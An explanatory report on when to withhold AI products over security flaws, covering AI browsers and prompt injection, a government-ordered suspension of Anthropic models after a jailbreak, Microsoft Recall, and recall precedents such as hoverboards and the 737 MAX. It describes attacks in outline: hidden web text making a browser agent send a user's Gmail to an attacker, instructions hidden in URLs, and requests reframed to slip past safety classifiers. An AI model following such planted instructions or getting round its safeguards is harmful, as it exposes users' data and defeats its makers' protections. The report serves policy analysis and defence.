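# When to withhold a category of AI product until a security flaw is fixed

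## What does it mean to withhold a category of AI product until a flaw is fixed?

Withholding an AI product means keeping it, or one of its features, from users until it meets a stated condition. The maker can choose to do this or a government can order it, either before launch or long after. A category is a set of products from different makers that do the same job or are built the same way. Withholding a category means holding back competing products, including those whose makers made no particular mistake, because they all appear to share a weakness.

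AI browsers are a current example. These are web browsers, or browser extensions, with an AI agent that reads pages and acts for the user, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, looks for two features in an AI browser, according to Thurrott's *Gartner: All AI Browsers Should be Blocked for Foreseeable Future*: a sidebar that can summarise the page on screen, and the ability to carry out tasks on websites unaided, including sites that need a login. In December 2025, Gartner advised companies to block all AI browsers until the companies could adequately manage the risks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reported. The advice did not bind browser makers, but it covered the whole category and set a condition, though a loose one, for allowing it again.

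### A web page and an inbox

Suppose a woman has logged in to her email in an AI browser and asks its agent to summarise a web page. Somebody has hidden text in the page telling the agent to open her inbox and send what it finds to an outside address. The agent reads these instructions along with the rest of the page, treats them as part of her request, and follows them.

This works on real products. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet before the launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the April 2025 audit, in which it built several working attacks. Each sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server after the user had asked only for a summary. Perplexity's head of security credits the audit with helping to close those gaps before release.

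Ordinary browsers defend against this kind of theft with the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading what another shows the user. An agent that reads several sites at once can carry content from one to another despite that policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. They carried out such a theft on Atlas and found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet would also allow one if the agent followed the hidden instructions.

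### The security terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a product do what its owner did not intend. The glossary entry *vulnerability*, from the American standards agency NIST, collects more than a dozen official definitions, many of which cover procedures and internal controls as well as code. These broader definitions are useful because the agent in the inbox story cannot reliably tell its user's wishes from other text it reads, and that weakness is not a coding mistake.

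An exploit is a tool or method for taking advantage of a vulnerability, such as the page with the hidden text. As IEEE points out, a vulnerability can cause harm only if an attacker has the ability to exploit it and a way to reach it. So any case for withholding includes a forecast about attackers as well as the facts about the flaw.

Brooklyn College's teaching notes, *Information Security*, treat a security patch as anything that removes or reduces a vulnerability. For decisions about withholding a product, it is better to distinguish removing a vulnerability from reducing it. A patch is a software change that removes a particular vulnerability. The developers of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install and run themselves, issued one in January 2026 for a flaw that let attackers take control of the agent through a malicious link. A mitigation makes an attack less likely to succeed or less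 damaging but leaves the vulnerability in place. For example, a browser might ask for confirmation before it sends an email.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) defines an agent as a software system that uses a model to work towards a goal, often by calling tools and taking actions. For instance, a browser agent asked to plan a holiday may research routes, book a restaurant and add the booking to the user's calendar.

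Prompt injection is an attack that makes an AI system follow instructions planted in text it was supposed to treat as data, as happened to the agent in the inbox story. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate. David C explains that the attack is hard to prevent because a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside the model marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. SQL injection exploits a similar confusion in databases, but programmers can eliminate it by passing data to the database in a form that it can never run as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix. OpenAI's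 *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also calls a complete solution unlikely, and in developers' own tests, attacks still succeed at rates that are falling but far from negligible.

A jailbreak is a technique users employ to get a model to do what its safeguards should block. For example, if a model refuses to help a user break into a computer system, the user might present the same request as routine maintenance. Because the user is the attacker, withholding a model over a jailbreak protects other people from its users. Withholding an AI browser over prompt injection instead protects the people who would have used it, since they would be the victims.

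### From a warning to a ban

A maker or government that wants to act on a flaw can take several measures, listed here from mildest to most severe as they would apply to the AI browser.

| Measure | What happens to the AI browser |
|---|---|
| Warning | It stays on offer with a notice that web pages may mislead the agent |
| Feature off by default | The agent works only after the user switches it on |
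| Restricted users | Only chosen testers or customers get the agent |
| Halted launch | The maker keeps back a browser it has not yet released |
| Withdrawal | New downloads stop, and copies already installed go on working |
| Recall | The maker acts on installed copies, by an update, a shutdown or a refund |
| Permanent ban | Nobody may offer it, and passing a test would not bring it back |

A company can stop short of withholding a product by adding a warning, turning a feature off by default or limiting who can use it. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for features that increase the risk of prompt injection, and an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that turns off live web access, Agent Mode and other outside connections. Lockdown Mode leaves the risky features on for everyone who does not choose it,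 so it is a milder measure than turning them off by default. Anthropic limited who could use one of the two models it launched in June 2026, opening Fable 5 to everybody but keeping Mythos 5 for partners in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A company can also widen access in stages, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a way to find vulnerabilities before a model reaches the general public.

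The ranking is only approximate for recalls, because a recall can mean a refund and the loss of the product, or a software update that the owner never notices. In December 2025 OpenAI sent every Atlas user a browser agent retrained to resist newly found attacks. That was a recall in form, and it inconvenienced users far less than a halted launch would have.

People who agree that a product is dangerous can still disagree widely about what to do. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", which sounds like a case for withholding them. But the advice to users that he and Roesner published with their study is a warning to proceed with caution.

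Unlike a ban, withholding has a release condition, which is a test that the product must pass before it returns, with a named tester. A warning label can have a release condition too. OpenAI promises to remove its warning labels once it determines that security advances have dealt with the risk well enough for general use. OpenAI is therefore the tester, and it has not published the standard for passing.

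### One product, one category, or all of AI

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. The suspension covered only particular products made by one company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The order also did not cover rival companies' models, although Anthropic said some of them could do what the jailbreak had made Fable 5 do.

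California enacted a law in September 2026 that withholds a category of AI product. Until 1 January 2031, no one may make or sell a toy that contains a companion chatbot, an AI system able to keep up a human-like relationship with its user. The reason is child safety, not a security flaw, and the ban ends on a set date, so a toy that passed even the strictest test in 2028 would still be illegal to sell. According to the California Senate, the bill's backers wanted to give legislators time to write rules before a new class of product reached children. In the terms of the table, the law halts launches and withdraws toys from sale, but it does not ban toys that children already own.

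The same law shows how much detail it takes to define a category. The text in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) excludes customer-service bots, certain video-game characters and voice-command speakers that form no lasting relationship with the user, and it defines a toy as something meant for play by children under 16. A definition of AI browsers would need similar exclusions. If it covered every browser with an AI sidebar, it would include three of the seven that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, those from Brave, Microsoft and Mozilla, even though these gave their agents more limited powers and had stronger security.

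Withholding a category of AI product differs from pausing AI development, which would stop companies from training more capable models for any product. If AI browsers were withheld, companies could still train models and work on the browser itself. The model behind the browser could still answer questions in a chat window, where it can't open an inbox. Buytaert describes the distinction in terms of control. The people who build an agent decide which data and tools it can reach and when it must ask for approval, and withholding a category of agents affects those decisions.

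Withholding a category of product until a flaw is fixed can become a ban if the release condition is badly chosen. Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases, since no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is sound for any flaw that nobody knows how to remove. Requiring a complete fix for such a flaw amounts to a ban, and if all models have the flaw, it comes close to a general pause.

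### Why an AI service is not a toaster

A company can withdraw or repair hosted AI, which runs on the company's computers and reaches users over the internet, without having to recall anything from users. A manufacturer that discovers a fire risk in its toasters, by contrast, has to trace the buyers and persuade them to send the toasters back, and some never will. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and had disabled both models by late that evening, even though the product had hundreds of millions of users by the company's count.

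Turning models off is fast, but it can affect people the order was not about. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Anthropic said the letter included no details of the security concern, so customers could not tell what had to happen before the models would return.

None of this applies once the software is on other people's machines. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Bengio and colleagues call such a release irreversible. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but copies stored elsewhere still work, and the developer cannot make anyone install an improved version. Products built on the model also inherit its flaws.

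Software that people install themselves has a milder form of the same problem, because a patch exists but owners have to apply it. OpenClaw's developers patched three serious flaws on 29 January 2026. Soon afterwards, the security company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet and found the agent's control panels exposed at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. It found 12,812 copies open to complete takeover, and most of the copies it found were running older versions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the findings on 9 February, eleven days after the patch, so they show a delay in updating rather than a settled refusal, but during that delay thousands of machines still had a flaw that the newest version had fixed.

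AI browsers fall between the two. In its audit of Comet, Trail of Bits separated the part on the user's computer, which holds the cookies and browsing data, from Perplexity's servers, which run the chat and agent sessions. The maker of a browser designed this way can shut down the agent centrally and leave people with a working ordinary browser. Nobody could centrally shut down a browser agent that ran on an open-weight model on its owner's laptop.

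### What a proposal to withhold has to answer

Anyone who wants AI browsers held back because of the stolen inbox has four questions to answer.

1. Is the flaw shared? If it comes from one company's mistake, there is no reason to hold back the others. If it comes from the way language models read text, then a maker with a clean record is exposed too.

2. Does the risk outweigh the loss? The relevant figure is the marginal risk, meaning what the product adds to the dangers that people would face without it. Against that stands whatever its users would have to give up.

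3. What counts as fixed? SQL injection has a cure, and a regulator could simply require it. For prompt injection someone would have to choose a level of remaining risk and a way to measure it. Patches to AI browsers do not always hold, either: the security company Zenity got round one of Perplexity's twice, as Notebookcheck reported in August 2026.

4. Who decides? A maker can act within hours but is judging its own product. A government can bind every maker at once, if the law gives it that power, and it still has to persuade the public and the companies that its technical judgment is right.

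## Which AI products have already been held back over a security flaw?

Makers and governments have held back several AI products over security since 2024, but nearly always one company's products at a time. Microsoft delayed a Windows feature for ten months after researchers showed how to steal the data it stored. Two Anthropic models went offline because of a US government order, issued after testers bypassed the safeguards on one of them. Gartner came closest to withholding a whole category when it advised companies to block AI browsers, though they were free to ignore the advice.

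| Product | Who acted | Scope | What was lost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Recall | Microsoft | One feature | General launch, for ten months | A redesign and new tests |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government and Anthropic | Two models from one maker | All access, for two to three weeks | A new filter and government approval |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | One model | Full release, until July 2026 | Release by OpenAI |
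| AI browsers | Gartner, advising companies | A category | Use at work, where employers followed the advice | No test set |

These cases are exceptions. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify some 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis. The incidents cover many kinds of harm, so the figure is only a rough guide to what happens after someone finds a security flaw.

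### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as the main feature of its new Copilot+ PC laptops. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, and the computer reads the text in each one and saves it in a database so that users can search for anything they have seen. Willison (2024) relayed a warning from the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that malware could now target a single file containing a huge amount of valuable information.

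Recall stored sensitive data where malware could easily get at it. This is an old kind of flaw with well-understood fixes, and it had nothing to do with how language models read text.

Beaumont tried stealing the data with an infostealer, a common type of malware that copies valuable information and sends it to a criminal. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but did not deal with it in time. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted information from the unencrypted database, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Customers did not have Recall yet, so all this evidence came from tests rather than real thefts.

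Microsoft first tried to fix the problem without delaying the launch. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) says that on 7 June the company set Recall to be off by default, required users to prove they were present before searching, and encrypted the search database. It still planned to offer the feature on 18 June. Six days later it took Recall out of that launch, so the laptops went on sale without it, and said the feature would go first to members of the Windows Insider Program, who test unfinished versions of Windows.

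Microsoft said it wanted Recall to meet its "high standards for quality and security", but did not say what test the feature would have to pass. In September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a new design. Recall would encrypt its pictures and database and process them in an enclave, a part of the computer's memory that even an administrator cannot read. Users would have to unlock Recall with their face or fingerprint, and could remove it. Microsoft's own attack specialists tested the design for months, and an outside security company separately reviewed it and ran a penetration test, in which testers try to break in. Microsoft did not name the outside company or describe its findings.

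Recall became generally available on Copilot+ PCs on 25 April 2025, but Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) still labelled it a preview and listed its release in the European Economic Area as delayed until later that year.

Hagenah then found a way to get data out of the redesigned version. He reported it to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and on 3 April the company classified it as "not a vulnerability", according to Windows Central. His new tool waits for the user to unlock Recall, or prompts the user to do so, and then takes data while the enclave is open, without breaking into it. It can also take the most recent pictures, or delete the whole database, without the user unlocking anything.

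In 2024 Microsoft said that limiting how long Recall stayed unlocked each time would restrict malware that tried to "ride along" with the user. Hagenah used almost the same words to describe his tool. The tool does not prove that Microsoft broke its word, because the company promised only to restrict such attacks. But Microsoft never published a release condition, so nobody outside the company can say whether an attack like Hagenah's should have kept Recall off the market.

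### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to the public version, Fable 5. Perez explains that these classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anyone who got a request past them might be able to use abilities that Anthropic had meant to reserve for the few partners with Mythos 5.

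Amazon's researchers got some requests past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Such answers would be useful to attackers, but also to programmers trying to repair their own software. Anthropic showed the researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the researchers had asked the questions any normal defender would ask.

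Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, first took its findings to the company, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amazon then took them to the government on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The order arrived that evening and relied on export controls, which the government had never before used to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS.

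Officials gave more than one reason for acting. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks also argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

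Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter to Anthropic, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The White House had already clashed with Anthropic over who could use Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the White House's claim that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked this access without any threat of export controls.

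The two reasons call for different release conditions, because a better filter can deal with a jailbreak of Fable 5 but not with a foreign intelligence service getting hold of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

Anthropic disputed the government's account of the talks. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved Fable 5 before its release, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

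Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest defence of the order on record when he testified to Congress in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, does that kind of evaluation. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the rules did not require them to.

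### Did the jailbreak add any risk?

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. In the company's tests, many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those results are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work that night with a rival's product. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but Reuters reported that more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter backing its position.

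Administration officials described a much more serious breach, telling Fox Business that the testers' workaround had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The two accounts cannot both be true, and the government did not publish the evidence that might have settled the matter. Two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested.

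One official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because other companies' models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison, which looked at how several models responded to one technique. The official was comparing how dangerous the models could be at their most capable. A better jailbreak might have got much more out of Fable 5 than out of GPT-5.5.

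But the same was true on 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale and the government did not object. As CNAS notes, Anthropic had reported that Britain's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The possibility of a worse jailbreak was therefore a reason to stop the launch. Amazon's report added little to that reason, unless it contained more than Anthropic has described.

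### How the two models came back

The government allowed Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, back first. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the model's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). This order makes sense if the main worry was who might use the models, because officials could check each organisation on a list but not each of Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users.

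The government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities if a request gets through. A filter tuned to one known technique also does nothing against undiscovered ones. The new classifier is therefore a mitigation, in the terms set out earlier. It met the government's demand that Anthropic fix this jailbreak, but it would not have met a demand that the model resist jailbreaks in general.

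Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so users get more refusals. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was when it announced the new classifier. Programmers looking for mistakes in their own code are affected most, because their requests can closely resemble an attacker's.

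The suspension also had a drawback. With Fable 5 offline, the highest-scoring model still available on one test of long office tasks was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Tom's Hardware.

CAISI tested the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the government stopped its release, so it is hard to see what their test contributed to the decision to let it return. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the controls to a fresh evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models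 would reach the wrong users, and did not mention the jailbreak rate.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

The order covered one company's products, but it may have begun to define a wider category. The official who spoke to Axios said any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. That would group products by capability, regardless of who makes them or whether anyone has found a flaw. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing models to the government before release.

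### Models held back for what they can do

OpenAI was the next company affected, delaying GPT-5.6 under protest in June 2026 at the government's request, according to Perez. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. OpenAI staggered the release in late June and put the model out in July. The White House was concerned about cybersecurity, but Perez's account of the delay includes no reported jailbreak or government order.

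Earlier in the year, Anthropic had made a similar decision about its own product. It held back an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities, and from early April gave it to roughly fifty partner organisations to use for defence.

These cases resemble the suspension of Fable 5, but they give much less guidance on what to do about a flaw. A model that is good at breaking into computers is working as designed, so its maker has nothing to patch. The release condition therefore has to depend on something outside the product, such as whether defenders have had time to repair the software that the model could attack. The official who spoke to Axios said that before future models are released, the government would want its national security systems to be hardened enough.

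Companies also hold back models for reasons other than security. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

### Gartner's advice on AI browsers

In their December 2025 advice, Gartner's analysts objected that the default settings of AI browsers put user experience ahead of security, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The dangers they listed included prompt injection. A browser might also be tricked into entering a password on a fake login page, or might send confidential company data to the outside servers that run the AI.

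Other dangers on the list did not involve attackers, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not prevent them. An agent might reason badly and book the wrong flights at the company's expense, or employees might have the browser complete their compulsory cybersecurity training for them.

Gartner's analysts expected mistakes by agents to remain a concern, and said that organisations with a low tolerance for risk might need to block AI browsers for longer. Because the advice was not based on a single flaw, no single fix would end it. Each company would have to decide for itself when the risks had become manageable.

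Research from the preceding months gave some support for treating the browsers as a group. In October 2025 the security company SquareX described weaknesses, including prompt injection and malicious downloads, that might come from the architecture of browsers such as Comet and Atlas. A month later Cato Networks described an attack called HashJack, in which the attacker hides instructions in the web address of a legitimate site. An AI browser that opens the link may give the user false information or send data to the attacker. A company cannot stop this attack by blocking disreputable websites alone, because the link leads to a legitimate site.

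These findings do not show that every AI browser is equally dangerous. A company that followed Gartner's advice exactly would have blocked the better-protected browsers from Brave, Microsoft and Mozilla along with the weaker ones.

Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, also criticized blanket bans, arguing that they rarely last. He agreed that people did not yet understand the risks of AI browsers well, but recommended assessing the AI service behind each one. His approach would allow the better products, though every company would have to test the browsers itself or trust someone else's tests. A small firm without security staff might reasonably prefer to block all AI browsers.

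The advice could protect only part of the public. An employer can block a browser on the computers it manages, but the woman in the inbox story could still install one on her own laptop. The effect of the advice is also hard to judge, because a company that blocks a browser on its own network has no reason to announce it.

Hale (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, reported in July 2026 that OpenAI was pulling Atlas, one of the best-known AI browsers, after ten months. OpenAI had already conceded that it was unlikely ever to solve prompt injection completely, but the timing alone does not show that it withdrew Atlas over that flaw, since companies drop products for many reasons. Closing the browser also would not remove the flaw if OpenAI offered an agent with the same powers in another app.

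## What do product recalls and groundings show?

Most US product recalls are agreements between a company and a regulator, and many recalled products are never repaired. Regulators have occasionally gone much further. In 2016 the consumer safety agency told every maker and seller of hoverboards to meet one fire-safety standard. In 2019 aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before investigators had established why a second one had crashed. Both products could return once they met a technical condition. An AI browser would be harder to bring back, because no test for prompt injection has the standing of a fire-safety standard.

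### How a recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees car recalls. A recall starts when the manufacturer or the agency decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. According to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a manufacturer that finds a defect must tell the agency within five working days. It describes the problem and its plan for a free remedy, and it must write to owners within 60 days.

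A company can recall vehicles before it has a repair for them. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) explains that the company sends owners an interim notice, then writes again when the repair is ready. It then reports how many vehicles it has repaired, every quarter for two years and once a year for three more. Federal law bans selling a new car or renting out any car that has an open recall, but private owners may ignore the notice and keep driving.

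The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles thousands of other product types, including toys and off-road vehicles. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) sets out five stages for products that no mandatory standard covers.

1. Staff open a case after a company's report, a consumer complaint or a hospital record points to a hazard.
2. They assess the evidence and decide provisionally whether a defect creates a substantial risk of injury. They grade the hazard from A, where death or very serious injury is likely, down to D.
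3. They negotiate a plan with the company, which may offer a refund, a replacement or a repair.
4. They monitor the company's progress, partly by checking that shops have taken the product off their shelves.
5. They close the case once the company has adequately carried out the plan.

The commission can also order a recall, but only after an administrative hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in court. Its investigations led to 131 voluntary corrective actions between 2016 and 2019, but it had brought only six cases for mandatory recalls since 2010. Most of those cases took more than a year, and one took almost seven. The product stays on sale in the meantime unless the commission takes separate legal action to stop sales.

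Even voluntary cases can be slow. In 78 of the 131, staff needed more than three months just to reach the provisional decision in stage 2. Three months would be a long time to leave an AI browser unchanged after someone had published a working attack on it.

### How many products get fixed

NHTSA calculates completion rates for car recalls from manufacturers' own counts, which it cannot independently verify. For consumer goods, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives the CPSC's overall rate for 865 closed cases. *Two Days at CPSC Talking About Recall Effectiveness and Agency Priorities* (2017), an account of the same workshop by the advocacy group Kids In Danger, adds the rate for goods that consumers already had.

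| Recalled products | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Cars from major makers, recalled 2010–2022 | 61% by the fifth quarterly report |
| Cars with a remedy ready within 60 days | About 80% |
| Cars with no remedy until a year later | About 50% |
| Consumer goods, including unsold stock | 65% |
| Consumer goods already in consumers' hands | Under 10% |

The two figures for consumer goods differ so much because the higher one includes products still in warehouses and shops. A company knows where its unsold stock is but often doesn't know who bought the rest. Recalls work best when the company can contact buyers directly.

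The lowest figure may be too high or too low. Kids In Danger points out that recalls with a poor response tend to stay open longer, which keeps them out of the data and makes the average look better. GAO notes that people may throw a cheap product away, which removes the danger, but the company never counts it.

Car recalls tend to have lower completion rates when the remedy is delayed. NHTSA suggests that owners may become frustrated or lose interest when they respond to a recall and find no remedy available. Owners of older cars are also less likely to get them repaired. The huge recalls of Takata air bags, which had killed 27 people in the United States, involved both old cars and a shortage of parts. According to GAO, manufacturers eventually repaired almost 80% of the affected vehicles, but only after measures such as contacting owners every month and offering loan cars and mobile repairs.

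### Hoverboards

Hoverboards, two-wheeled self-balancing scooters, sold extremely well in the 2015 holiday season. Then their lithium-ion batteries started catching fire. The safety-testing company UL (2016) says it published a new standard for them, UL 2272, in response.

On 18 February 2016 Robert Howell, the CPSC's acting head of compliance, wrote to all hoverboard manufacturers, importers and retailers, urging them to make sure their boards met the UL 2272 safety standard. Howell (2016) cited 52 fires in eleven weeks, which had destroyed two homes and a car. He said his staff considered boards that did not meet the standard defective, and might seize them at the border or seek a recall of those already in the country.

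The staff's letter treated failure to meet the standard as the defect, rather than looking for a separate defect in each brand. No hoverboard on the market met the standard at the time, according to ABC7 Chicago's *CPSC* (2016), so the letter threatened every maker's product at once, including models that had never caught fire. This makes the letter the closest precedent for withholding a category of AI product over a shared flaw.

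The letter was still not a ban. UL 2272 was a voluntary standard, and the commission would have had to take further legal steps against a company that refused to comply. But many companies cooperated, and in July 2016 ten firms recalled about 501,000 hoverboards (CPSC, 2016).

In a second, blunter letter in February 2018, Howell's successor told companies not to make, import, distribute or sell boards that fell short of the standard (Kaye, 2018). By then the commission had received reports of 283 fires or cases of overheating, and two children had died in a house fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which local officials blamed on a charging hoverboard. That board and the overwhelming majority of the others involved in incidents did not meet the standard.

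These figures suggest that the campaign helped. Reports fell from about 20 a month before the first letter to about 10 a month over the next two years, even though the later count included overheating as well as fires. But the craze may also have faded, and the letters do not estimate how many boards were still in use. The lack of usage figures also weakens the evidence for the standard. If most boards in people's homes were old ones that did not comply, most fires would have involved those boards even if the standard had made little difference.

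The commission set a clear condition for release: a hoverboard had to pass a published test, UL 2272, at any laboratory accredited to certify products against it. This did not require perfect safety, and CPSC's *Hoverboard Safety Alert* warns that even a board that meets the standard may overheat or catch fire. Not all companies complied. In 2020 the commission issued a public warning about hoverboards on its own authority, a step GAO says it may take when a company is unwilling or unable to carry out a recall.

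### The Boeing 737 MAX

Hoverboard makers at least knew that the batteries were the problem. Aviation authorities had less to go on when they grounded the 737 MAX.

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a first step short of grounding the model, ordering airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots whose aircraft wrongly pushed its own nose down. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people.

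China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union's regulator followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data. Investigators had not yet established the cause of the second crash.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after twenty months. Before returning each aircraft to service, airlines had to install software that compared two sensors and limited how often MCAS could act, separate some of the wiring, and retrain their pilots. European regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021 after their own review. Chinese airlines did not carry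 passengers on it again until January 2023.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX first and wrote the condition for its return later, once they understood the fault. This is a useful precedent for withholding a product before a fix exists. But the evidence of danger was exceptionally strong, because two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months. The engineers also had good reason to expect that they could repair the fault, and if they had failed, the grounding would have become a ban.

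The grounding covered one company's aircraft, so airlines could keep flying other models. The US government went further in 2010 with its moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, which stopped many companies after one company's well blew out.

### The hacked Jeep

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away through its internet-connected entertainment system. They interfered with the car while a Wired journalist was driving it on a highway. Three days after the story appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, although nobody was known to have suffered a real attack.

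The researchers had been sharing their findings with the company for months, and it already had a patch. Owners could install the patch from a USB stick that the company mailed to them, or have a dealer do it. The mobile network Sprint also blocked the route that the researchers had used to reach the car, which protected even the owners who did nothing. There were probably many such owners, since NHTSA put Fiat Chrysler's completion rate across all the recalls it issued in 2015 at 49.4%.

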